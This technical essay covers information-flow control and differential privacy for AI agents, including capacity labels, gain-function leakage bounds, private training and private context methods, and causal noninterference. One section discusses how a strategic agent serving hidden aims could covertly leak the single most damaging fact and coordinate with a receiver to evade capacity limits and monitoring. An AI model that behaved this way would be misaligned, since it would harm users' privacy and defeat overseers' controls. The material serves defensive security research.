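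*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same count to tool calls. If a harness accepts only ten declared kinds of action and refuses everything else, each call has eleven possible outcomes, or about 3.5 bits. This counts the kinds of action but not their contents. Sending an email is one kind of action whether the email contains "Thursday at ten" or the whole calendar, so the limit is useful only if the contents also come from short lists.

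### Labels that rank answers by capacity

Costa and colleagues include capacity, meaning how much information data can carry, in the labels that FIDES attaches to it. Before the quarantined model reads a hidden email, the main model specifies the form the answer must take. The software that generates the answer then rules out anything that doesn't fit. FIDES ranks yes-or-no answers lowest in capacity, followed by choices from a fixed list and then free text.

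Each label combines this rank with the usual security label, so a policy can treat a private yes-or-no answer differently from private free text. Costa and colleagues point out that low-capacity answers are less useful for planting instructions and for getting secrets out. Ines's policy could let her assistant tell a correspondent whether she can attend a meeting, but block a sentence explaining why she can't.

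The ranking cannot count repeated answers. FIDES combines labels by taking their join, and the join of two yes-or-no ranks is still yes-or-no, so ten answers have the same rank as one, even though ten can distinguish 1,024 cases. A harness that relied on the ranking would need a separate counter.

The rank also doesn't depend on the question. "Does any email ask for a meeting?" and "Is Ines having cancer treatment?" have the same rank because both have yes-or-no answers, so only the security label or a more specific policy could distinguish them.

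Labels can accumulate until nearly all the data carries nearly every one, a problem called label explosion. To deal with this, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with soft ones, which estimate how much information an output carries about each input. In Microsoft's inbox example, a reply that only thanks Marco would carry almost no information about Priya's email, so a policy that permits small leaks could let it be sent.

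Soft labels are a research direction, not a working method. Even if the estimates were accurate, a low estimate for Priya's email would offer little reassurance if Marco could learn from the few leaked bits whether sales had fallen.

### A sender that chooses what to leak

Schroeder de Witt generalizes this worry. He accepts that capacity limits how much information leaks, but denies that it therefore limits the harm. That inference assumes that the sender will not concentrate the leak on the most damaging data. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary program, which would not single out a credit score over any other part of the file. But a strategic agent can identify the most damaging fact and use all the remaining capacity to leak it. One bit may be enough to reveal whether somebody has a certain diagnosis, is likely to default on a loan or belongs to a protected group.

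The receiver also has to know which fact the bit is about. Schroeder de Witt argues that two agents with enough common knowledge could settle on the same fact without using any of the channel's capacity. He considers this plausible because language models coordinated well without explicit agreement in experiments he cites.

A limit on leakage still supports a conclusion about harm, in his view, if at least one of these conditions holds:

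1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary reductions in capacity often meet the third condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as with a long customer list that is valuable only as a whole. They rarely meet it when the harm depends on one fact. In the medicine example, one user in a hundred has the condition, so the entropy of that fact is

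$$0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}+0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 0.08 \text{ bits.}$$

A single choice among three slots has about twenty times the capacity of a 0.08-bit channel. Even a channel below 0.08 bits could shift the receiver's beliefs somewhat. Schroeder de Witt writes that limiting the harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

The first condition probably covers many of the mistakes Ines's assistant would make. An assistant that words a reply clumsily isn't trying to reveal the most harmful thing it knows. The argument applies to an assistant that pursues its own aims or secretly serves somebody else. Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as agents improve, because the planning and coordination that make them useful also make them better strategic senders. Overseers would become more capable too, but he thinks their gains would mostly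 improve monitoring and capacity reduction, whose connection to harm is in doubt.

### Why one bit at most doubles a gain

Quantitative information flow already has a way to account for what an adversary wants. A gain function $g(w,x)$ gives the adversary's payoff for taking action $w$ when the secret is $x$. Alvim and colleagues use such functions for adversaries who benefit from guessing part of a secret, coming close to it or getting it right within several tries. An adversary who always takes the best available action has these expected gains before and after seeing the output:

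$$V_g(\pi)=\max_w\sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x), \qquad V_g(\pi,C)=\sum_y \max_w \sum_x \pi_x C_{xy}\, g(w,x)$$

Smith's vulnerability is the case where the payoff is 1 for naming the secret and 0 otherwise.

If no payoff is negative, replacing each $C_{xy}$ with the highest entry in its column cannot make the second expression smaller. That highest entry is the same for every secret, so it can move outside the inner sum:

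$$V_g(\pi,C)\;\le\;\Big(\sum_y \max_x C_{xy}\Big)\,V_g(\pi)$$

The factor in brackets is the sum from the capacity formula. With two possible outputs it is at most 2, so a yes-or-no answer can at most double the adversary's expected gain. Alvim and colleagues call this result the Miracle Theorem. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes min-entropy capacity as the most robust estimate of leakage because it equals the worst case over all priors and gain functions.

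The bound also applies to a strategic sender, because it holds for all non-negative gain functions and all two-output channels. An agent therefore cannot get around it by choosing what to leak. This answers Schroeder de Witt's objection that, although the theory weighs leaks by their value to an adversary, the person building the model fixes that value in advance, whereas his agents choose the most damaging fact themselves. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves a version for an adversary who wants to guess any function of the secret, including the most damaging fact in it. According to *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022), every gain function is equivalent to guessing some function of the secret, possibly a randomized one.

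A sender can, however, reach the limit. Suppose a data broker earns 99 for correctly identifying a user who has the medical condition and 1 for correctly identifying a user who doesn't. With one user in a hundred affected, either guess has an expected payoff of 0.99 before any leak. After an accurate yes-or-no answer, it is

$$0.01\times 99 + 0.99\times 1 = 1.98,$$

exactly twice as much. Alvim and colleagues prove that for any prior that gives every secret some probability, there is a gain function like this one that reaches the limit by paying more for less likely secrets.

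They also prove that capacity limits what the output reveals about secrets that aren't in the data but correlate with it. For example, if some of Ines's appointments are visits to her sick brother, a yes-or-no reply based on her calendar can at most double the expected gain of someone who only wants to learn about him.

The limit weakens when the agent answers repeatedly. Ten yes-or-no answers could multiply an adversary's expected gain by up to 1,024, and ten slot offers by up to 59,049.

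### Acts that can backfire

The proof requires payoffs that are never negative, but many harmful acts leave the adversary worse off when they fail. Suppose a burglar gains 1 by breaking into Ines's house when she is away, loses 1 if she is at home, and gets 0 if he doesn't break in. He thinks there is a 40% chance that she is away. Breaking in has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so he leaves the house alone and his expected payoff is 0.

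If the assistant reveals whether Ines will be away, he breaks in only when she is away. That one bit raises his expected gain from zero to 0.4, which is more than double.

Adding 1 to all his payoffs would make them non-negative. His expected gain would then rise from 1 to 1.4, which is within the limit. But the initial 1 comes only from this shift, so it isn't a real gain. The shift changes the ratio between the two expected gains but not their difference, which is still 0.4.

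For this reason, Alvim and colleagues also define additive leakage, the difference between the expected gains before and after the output. An adversary can use it to judge whether an attack is worthwhile. It also distinguishes between leaks that increase the expected gain by the same factor. For example, suppose a system holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and publishes one of them with the user's name. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$. The chance of guessing some user's password, when the adversary can pick the user, rises from $2^{-10}$ to 1. Both chances rise by a factor of $2^{10}$, a leak of 10 bits, but only the second increase is large enough to matter.

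If the adversary's payoffs are bounded, the doubling bound still limits how much the expected gain can rise. Let $R$ be the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs. Measured from the worst payoff, the expected gain can at most double and can't exceed $R$, so it rises by at most $R/2$. The burglar's payoffs run from −1 to 1, so a yes-or-no answer is worth at most 1 to him. With $n$ possible outputs, the same reasoning gives a limit of $R(1-1/n)$.

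These limits depend more on the stakes than on the number of bits. Half of what somebody could gain by knowing Ines's diagnosis, for example, may be a great deal. A designer therefore has to estimate the stakes to turn a limit on capacity into a limit on harm.

The burglar's gain also differs from Ines's loss. She faced no burglary before the leak and a 40% chance of one after it. A designer could define the gain function as her loss, but the doubling bound would then apply to an adversary who wants only to hurt her and would break in even without the leak. It would not limit the damage from a burglar who acts in his own interest.

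Schroeder de Witt is therefore right that a small leak can cause a large harm. This requires an act that is worthwhile only for somebody who is fairly sure of a fact, and one bit that settles whether the fact is true. A strategic sender would pick out that bit but isn't necessary, because an ordinary program might leak it by accident.

### Estimating the leak from a language model

The designer of a harness can calculate an upper limit on how much information an agent can leak by counting the outputs the harness permits. This requires no access to the model, but it works only for agents that choose their outputs from short lists.

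A tester can estimate the channel by running the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing or altering inputs and measuring how the probabilities of the agent's actions change. The repeated runs that test Ines's assistant for leaks also provide these probabilities. The results for each calendar fill one row of the table, and adding up the column maxima gives the capacity. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures leakage in bits in experiments on seven widely used language models.

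A complete table for Ines's assistant would need a row for every calendar she might have and a column for every email it might write, so the tester has to pick a few calendars and group the emails, for instance by the slot they offer. Leaving out rows or merging columns can only lower the calculated capacity, so the test may miss real leaks.

Chance differences push the estimate the other way. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to offer Thursday or Friday under both calendars, so its offers leak nothing. With ten runs for each calendar, the number of Thursday offers will still differ between the calendars about 82% of the time, and the tester will then calculate a capacity above zero.

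Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities, usually its developer, can avoid some of this sampling by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular email under each calendar. They still can't do this for every possible email. Even with a complete table of these probabilities, some questions would be hard to answer. Alvim and colleagues prove that finding the largest increase in one-guess success over all priors is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large table.

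A harness that enforces an allowance during use must instead measure what one particular reply revealed. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, show that the usual measure can be misleading here. Suppose, adapting one of their examples, that a correspondent thinks Ines's Tuesday appointment is an ordinary meeting with probability 7/8, and oncology or a court hearing with probability 1/16 each. The assistant's reply then rules out an ordinary meeting. The correspondent has learned something important but is now evenly divided between the two remaining possibilities. Entropy has risen from about 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so a harness that subtracts the entropy after the reply from the entropy before it would record a leak of −0.33 bits and might add to the allowance.

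Soares and colleagues correct this by separating the belief that guides the adversary's guess from the best available information about the secret, which they use to judge the guess. After the reply, an adversary still acting on the old belief would guess an ordinary meeting and certainly be wrong, while one acting on the new belief would be right half the time, so the measure now shows a gain. To use the measure, the harness would still need an estimate of what each correspondent believed beforehand. Ines's sister may already know about the oncology appointment, while a stranger who gets the same reply does not.

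## Differential privacy for learned systems

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The limit holds for every reader, so it doesn't require an estimate of what each correspondent already believes. It is the relaxation of noninterference that has worked at scale, and Google has trained a whole language model under it. But it has succeeded on datasets that combine many people's records, and an agent often has to act on the records of one person.

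### Noninterference with an allowance

Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ adjacent if they differ in one person's record. A randomized program $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair and every set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The two datasets can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes δ as the probability that the limit set by ε fails. A program that publishes the whole dataset one time in a thousand, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than 0.001.

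If ε and δ are both zero, every output must have the same probability under $D$ and $D'$. This is noninterference for probabilistic programs, with one person's record as the high input and the output low. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) accordingly calls differential privacy a quantitative 2-safety property. *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (2011) calls its own version "differential noninterference". The definition also has a causal reading, since it concerns what would change if one record were different.

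The assistant offers Thursday in 50% of runs when the appointment is a haircut and in 60% when it is an oncology visit, and it offers Friday in the rest. If we treat the appointment as the record that differential privacy protects, ε is the log of the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same offer under the two appointments. That ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, for Friday, so ε is ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22.

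When δ is zero, an output can multiply or divide a reader's odds by at most $e^\varepsilon$. For an onlooker who thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has a medical condition, that means:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.6% |

Setting ε to zero would make the output useless. If changing one record never affects the probabilities, then neither does changing all the records one after another, so the output cannot depend on the dataset. With a small positive ε, the bound loosens as more records change. At ε = 0.1, one patient's record can change a probability by a factor of up to about 1.1, but ten thousand records together can change it by a factor of up to $e^{1000}$, which is no limit in practice. A statistic can therefore follow the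 population closely while barely depending on any one member. Under this definition, drawing a conclusion about a person from facts about the population is not a leak.

### Enough noise to hide one patient

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients have the condition, and the true number is 100. Changing one patient's record changes the count by at most 1. This maximum change is the count's sensitivity. *Verifying Relational Properties using Trace Logic* (2019) describes sensitivity as how much a program amplifies the distance between its inputs.

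The Laplace mechanism adds random noise in proportion to the sensitivity. For the count, the noise $z$ has a probability density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$. If the clinic publishes the number $x$, the densities for true counts of 100 and 101 have the ratio

$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon|x-100|}}{e^{-\varepsilon|x-101|}}=e^{\varepsilon(|x-101|-|x-100|)}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

because the two distances differ by at most 1. At ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10, so the clinic might publish 93 or 112. A health planner can live with that error. The same noise on a count of one patient, which is either 0 or 1, would leave almost nothing to read.

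### A hundred answers

Each answer about the same records adds to the leak. If the ε values are simply added, one hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 10, which allows a probability ratio of up to about 22,000.

Addition assumes the worst, that every answer leaks as much as it can in the same direction. In a long series, some answers usually point one way and some the other. Rényi differential privacy, the accounting method that Thareja and colleagues use, takes advantage of this by tracking an average of the ratio between the two probabilities instead of its maximum. For output distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a number α > 1, it uses

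$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Limits on this quantity also add up from answer to answer, and a total of $r$ converts back to an ordinary guarantee with $\varepsilon = r+\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$. By a standard bound, one answer at ε = 0.1 contributes at most $\alpha\varepsilon^2/2 = 0.005\alpha$, so a hundred contribute $0.5\alpha$. With δ = 0.00001 and the best choice of α, about 5.8, the total is

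$$\varepsilon = 0.5\alpha+\frac{\ln 100{,}000}{\alpha-1}\approx 5.3$$

The probability ratio falls from about 22,000 to about 200, in exchange for a small δ. The method helps only with long series; for ten answers it gives a total ε of about 1.6, whereas simple addition gives 1.0.

If a program uses a differentially private output without going back to the original data, its results have the same privacy guarantee. For example, a model trained with differential privacy can answer a million questions without any increase in ε for its training data.

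### Training with clipped and noised gradients

A language model learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. For each training example, a gradient describes the adjustment that would improve the model's predictions on that example. Private training changes the procedure so that no single example has much effect:

1. The software draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each.
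2. It shortens, or clips, every gradient that exceeds a fixed length. That length is now the most that one example can contribute to the sum.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the clipping length, and adjusts the parameters by the average.
4. It repeats this with new batches, while a separate calculation tracks the total ε.

In *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team at Google (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start, on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They reported that it was the largest openly released model trained this way. Training took 100,000 updates, with an average batch of about 518,000 examples. The noise in each update had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping length, which is large compared with one example's contribution but tiny compared with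 the combined contribution of the batch.

The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The loss of quality is considerable:

| Test, score in % | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

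The VaultGemma Team found the model comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and training recipe, rather than from differential privacy. To test for memorization, the team gave each model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training texts and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of the texts, exactly or nearly, but the team detected no such reproduction by VaultGemma.

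The general-knowledge score is the worst of the three, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that limits the influence of any single example. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by further training GPT-J, an older model, on Wikipedia articles it had never seen. They then had it write articles on the same topics and measured the share of its claims that the originals supported. For articles about AI, the share was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before the extra training it had been 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about these topics. These differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant.

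Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learns a fact only if it recurs several times in the data, and that the model tends to write something false in place of a missing fact rather than leave a gap. Such a model is therefore unlikely to learn someone's diagnosis from a single mention in a forum, but it is also unlikely to learn useful facts that appear rarely, such as the date of a minor treaty.

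### Whose record is it?

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. A long document may span many sequences, and the training data could include some documents up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. If a private letter filled one sequence and appeared seven times, adding the ε of 2 for each copy would give the letter an ε of 14, which permits a probability ratio of about 1.2 million.

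A larger unit would help with the copies, but *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) argues that no unit fits natural language well. In the paper's example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. If the unit is everything Alice wrote, a model could still learn of the divorce from Bob's messages. If the unit is every conversation she took part in, Bob's message to Charlie still falls outside it. Some people's secrets also appear in data they did not contribute to. In one of the published emails of the energy company Enron, an employee shares his wife's social security number to set up insurance, though she did not work there.

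Differential privacy can cover a group of $k$ records, but the guarantee weakens from ε to $k\varepsilon$. This weakening makes sense for facts that become less private as more people mention them, but many secrets stay private even when many people discuss them. More than 300 journalists exchanged messages about the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for a year before publication. If each journalist's messages were one record with ε = 2, ε for the story as a whole would exceed 600.

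Ideally, Brown and colleagues would protect each secret as a unit, wherever it appears. Someone would then have to decide where each secret begins and ends, a judgment that differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary. They accept that private training is better than ordinary training on the same text, and that the actual leak is often much smaller than the provable limit. But they conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be public.

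An agent's designer faces the same choice of unit. If each calendar entry is a record, Ines's appointments on every third Tuesday for half a year make up about nine records, so an ε of 0.1 for each entry becomes a weaker guarantee of 0.9 for the pattern. Tomas's job interview may appear in Ines's calendar, his own email and the recruiter's notes, so one fact can also span several records.

### An answer for one person

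Differential privacy in training would not protect Ines's calendar, whatever the unit of privacy, because the calendar was never training data. An assistant built on VaultGemma could email the details of her oncology appointment to a stranger without violating the model's differential privacy guarantee. To cover the calendar, a designer would have to apply differential privacy to the agent's context, the text that the model reads while it works. That context often holds only one user's data, so there is no data from other users to mask hers.

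The cost is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the agent answers a question about one private fact and is right with probability at least $a$, whichever answer is true. It then says "yes" with probability at least $a$ when the fact holds and at most $1-a$ when it doesn't. With δ = 0, differential privacy requires $a\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-a)$, so

$$a\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

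At ε = 0.1, the agent's guaranteed accuracy can be no higher than 52.5%, barely better than a coin flip. Guaranteeing 99% accuracy requires an ε of at least 4.6.

Buying medicine has the same problem. The shopping agent is 60 times as likely to order for a user with the condition as for one without it, so each monthly order has an ε of about 4.1. Over twelve months, ε adds up to about 49. To reduce ε to 0.1 for one order and still order for 60% of the patients, the agent would have to order the medicine for about 56% of the people who don't need it (about 5,500 of the 9,900).

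Language models already choose their words at random, which might seem to provide the noise for free. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, work out when it does. A model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, determines how strongly it favors the high scores. If changing one record can never change any score by more than Δ, a message of $L$ tokens has

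$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2\Delta L}{T}$$

With Δ = 0.1 and $T$ = 1, a message of 100 tokens already has a limit of 20. A higher temperature reduces the limit but makes the text more random. Δ is the harder problem, because nobody has reason to think it is small. When Ines asks her assistant what she is doing on Tuesday, the word "oncology" should get a very high score if she has an oncology appointment that day and a very low score if she doesn't.

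### What private context costs

Researchers have nevertheless built ways to protect context. When the context contains many people's records, a method can again hide each person's record among the others. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) runs the model on many private examples in parallel and combines the results with those of a run that sees no private data, favoring tokens that both kinds of run support. This could suit a hospital that wants artificial patient notes for testing software, since the notes don't need to match real patients.

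*ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the similarity scores that a system uses to find relevant documents for a model. In one configuration with Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was about 46% without documents and 55% with ordinary retrieval. With private scores at ε = 1 or ε = 10, accuracy was about 40%, worse than with no documents. It recovered to between 52% and 55% only at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is meaningless.

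Another approach adds noise to the context before the model sees it. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let users query a remote model without showing its provider their documents. The user's software represents each token as a list of numbers, adds noise to the list, and sends the token nearest to the result. A trained model reads the garbled text in chunks and keeps notes, and the user's software then restores the original words in the answer. At ε = 7, the system answered 76% of questions correctly with documents of about 7,000 tokens and 59% with documents of about 1.8 million. An ordinary model answered 48% correctly with the shorter noised documents and could not process the longest.

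That ε can't be compared with the others, because the permitted probability ratio grows with the distance between the original tokens. The method hides the difference between two similar words better than the difference between "oncology" and "haircut". It also protects Ines only from the model's provider. Once her software has restored the words, the guarantee does not limit what a reply reveals to a stranger.

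DP-Fusion, by Thareja and colleagues, limits what the output reveals. For every token, it runs the model once without the sensitive words and once with each group of them, such as names or dates. It then mixes in only as much from the runs that include sensitive words as a limit on the Rényi divergence allows. This resembles secure multi-execution with a small leak from the high copy to the low one.

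They tested it by having a model paraphrase court cases, with these results against an attacker who had to pick the right secret from five candidates:

| Method | Perplexity (1 is a perfect fit to the original) | Strongest attack's success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the full document | 1.03 | 63% |
| Remove the sensitive words first | 1.46 | 28–29% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.459 | 27% |
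| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.426 | 29% |

DP-Fusion is hardly more useful than deleting the sensitive words, and its ε is between 16 and 66. Even an ε of 16 allows a probability ratio of nearly nine million. The attacks, in which random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, did far worse than this bound allows. The method may therefore protect people better than its guarantee implies, but the evidence for that comes from the attacks, not the mathematics. Thareja and colleagues expect DP-Fusion to have a larger advantage over deletion in documents with more sensitive words. A person or program must still tag those words first, and the guarantee does not cover any that the tagger misses.

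The same mechanism can also protect integrity. If each retrieved text forms its own group, the harness can limit how much any one text affects the answer. At three of the settings tested, no planted instruction succeeded, while at least 90% succeeded against an undefended model.

### Three tailored answers out of eight

An agent with a long memory needs privacy protection that covers a whole series of conversations. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meal-planning app that consults a user's personal agent. The app cannot read the agent's memory, but it would soon infer that the user has diabetes from repeated suggestions that take blood sugar into account.

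In this design, the model that writes the answers never sees the user's memory. A trusted part of the harness scores a fixed public list of "views", which are instructions on how to answer, such as giving advice suitable for blood-sugar control. It then picks a view at random, favoring those that fit better. Each choice adds to a running total of ε for every sensitive attribute that the consulted memories could reveal. When another choice would push a total over the cap, the harness uses a generic view instead. The policy has to list in advance every memory that might hint at diabetes, because the guarantee does not cover memories it leaves out.

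Kim and colleagues tested this on pairs of memories that differ only in one sensitive attribute, with 16 questions for each and a cap of ε = 2. A trained classifier tried to tell the two apart from the answers. Here are the results with one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, where a classifier score of 0.5 is chance:

| What the model receives | Classifier score | Personalization the user needs | Personalization with no basis |
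|---|---|---|---|
| Generic view | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Raw memory | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| DP-MemView | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Always the best-fitting view, with a cap | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

DP-MemView seems to keep nearly all the benefit of raw memory with no measurable loss of privacy, but if the classifier cannot tell the answers apart, people with and without diabetes must be getting much the same advice. The last column fits this reading, since unfounded personalization is about three times as common as with the generic view. The privacy parameters fit it too. Each private choice has an ε of about 0.67, so if a user's memories can move a score across its full range, a perfectly fitting view is only about 1.4 times as likely to be chosen as one that doesn't fit at all. The cap also allows only three such choices, while eight of the 16 questions concern the sensitive attribute.

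Always picking the best-fitting view gives users more of the advice they need and less of what they don't need. But a view can then have probability 1 for one user and 0 for another, so the method has no finite ε, and the classifier does much better, as expected. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that the conflict between privacy and usefulness will be particularly sharp for agents because their success depends on precise context. For Ines's assistant, a view could at most contain an instruction to be flexible about Tuesdays, not the fact that she is free on Thursday at ten.

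For personal data, Brown and colleagues suggest instead adapting a public model to one user's data on that user's own device and letting nobody else use the adapted model. Ines could then have answers as precise as she likes, because only she would read them, but the model could not write replies to her correspondents.

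## Forbidding only certain causal routes

Adding noise to hide a private fact weakens every use of that fact, including uses the person wants. A designer can instead restrict how the fact influences the agent. Suppose Ines has an oncology appointment on Tuesday afternoon. A rule could allow her assistant to offer a later slot because she is busy then, but forbid it from doing so because it read the word "oncology" and inferred that she will need a rest. The appointment influences the reply in both cases, but the rule forbids only the second route.

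Such a rule requires an exact account of what it means for a fact to influence an action. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations, offers one.

### Noninterference as the absence of an effect

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved that noninterference is the absence of a causal effect. They describe a system with structural equations, which work like assignments in a program. Each equation gives one variable its value from its direct causes, possibly with some randomness. To intervene on a variable, an experimenter deletes its equation and sets the variable to a chosen value, written $do(X=x)$. With other variables $Z$ held at $z$, $X$ has an effect on $Y$ if two values of $X$ give $Y$ different probabilities:

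$$\Pr[Y \mid do(X=x_1,\, Z=z)] \neq \Pr[Y \mid do(X=x_2,\, Z=z)]$$

According to the theorem, a system violates probabilistic noninterference if and only if its high inputs affect its low outputs for some fixed sequence of low inputs. In the proof, each low output is given by an equation in the inputs so far. Intervening on those inputs is then the same as running the system on them, so the definitions of noninterference and causal effect compare the same probabilities.

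This lets a tester study information flow with randomized experiments, even in a system whose code the tester can't read. Tschantz and colleagues wanted to know how Google used information about visitors to choose advertisements, but they could not reset Google to an earlier state. They proved that no method can detect interference with certainty under these conditions, because a system that ignores its inputs could have produced the same outputs. Random assignment makes such a coincidence unlikely.

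In one experiment, the researchers started ten fresh browsers and randomly chose five to visit websites about cars while the other five waited. All ten then collected the ads that Google placed on the website of the *Times of India*. The researchers counted the car-related ads in each group and compared the difference with the differences produced by every other way of splitting the ten browsers into two groups of five. They repeated this 20 times, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 18 of them.

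They also ran a version in which no browser visited the car sites. This test found one significant difference, while the more familiar chi-squared test found 12. The chi-squared test assumes that observations are independent, but browsers running at the same time affected each other's ads. Someone testing an agent could make the same mistake by treating runs that share a mailbox or a memory as independent.

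Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used this approach to test Google's page for managing ad preferences. Simulated users saw fewer ads from a career coaching agency promising large salaries when their gender was set to female than when it was set to male. Browsers that visited websites about substance abuse later saw ads for a rehabilitation service, although the preferences page showed no change. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. They also stress that experiments can show that an effect exists but can never prove that there is none.

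### Changing a record and changing the fact

The difference between an effect and a statistical association matters for differential privacy. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both of their survey records carry information about her.

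Suppose the survey's results are differentially private with ε = 0.1. If an experimenter changes only Ada's record, the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}\approx 1.11$. If the experimenter instead changed Ada's genes before Byron was born, both records might change, and the limit would be $e^{0.2}\approx 1.22$. Changing Byron's genes would not affect Ada's record, even though learning about his genes would reveal something about hers.

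Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy with δ = 0 is equivalent to a limit on the effect of each record. Let $D_i$ be one person's record and $O$ the output. For every distribution of the records, every pair of values $d$ and $d'$, and every result $o$,

$$\Pr[O=o \mid do(D_i=d)] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[O=o \mid do(D_i=d')]$$

If one only observes the value of Ada's record instead of setting it, the inequality can fail, because her record is also evidence about Byron's. It then holds only under an extra assumption, such as independence between the records. Researchers had disagreed about whether differential privacy implicitly makes this assumption, but the causal version does not.

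A tester of Ines's assistant has to make the same distinction. Suppose the tester changes "oncology" to "haircut" in the calendar but leaves the hospital's reminder in the inbox. The assistant may write the same reply both times because it learned about the oncology appointment from the reminder. Ines's illness then affects the reply even though the calendar entry doesn't. To measure the effect of the illness, the tester would have to change every trace of it in the assistant's data.

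### Fair decisions and forbidden paths

Research on discrimination has developed these ideas furthest. The protected fact there is often no secret, but it still should not affect a decision. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other observed facts, $U$ the unobserved background causes and $\hat Y$ the decision. Then $\hat Y$ is counterfactually fair if, for every result $y$ and every alternative $a'$,

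$$\Pr[\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a] = \Pr[\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a]$$

To check this, an analyst infers the background causes from what is known about the person, sets $A$ to the alternative value, and recalculates everything that $A$ affects.

In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by the color of the car will therefore overcharge people of that race, even if it never looks at race. In the simplest version, the preference for red is $X=A+U$, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggressiveness, and the accident rate is $U$. The insurer can recover $U$ by calculating $X-A$, so it has to use race to remove the influence of race from its prices.

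Counterfactual fairness rules out the attribute's combined influence through all routes, but sometimes only one route is objectionable. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) give the example of a job application, where gender should not directly affect the hiring decision but may affect it through qualifications that the job requires. They define discrimination as an effect that travels along forbidden paths in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Judea Pearl had introduced path-specific effects in 2001.

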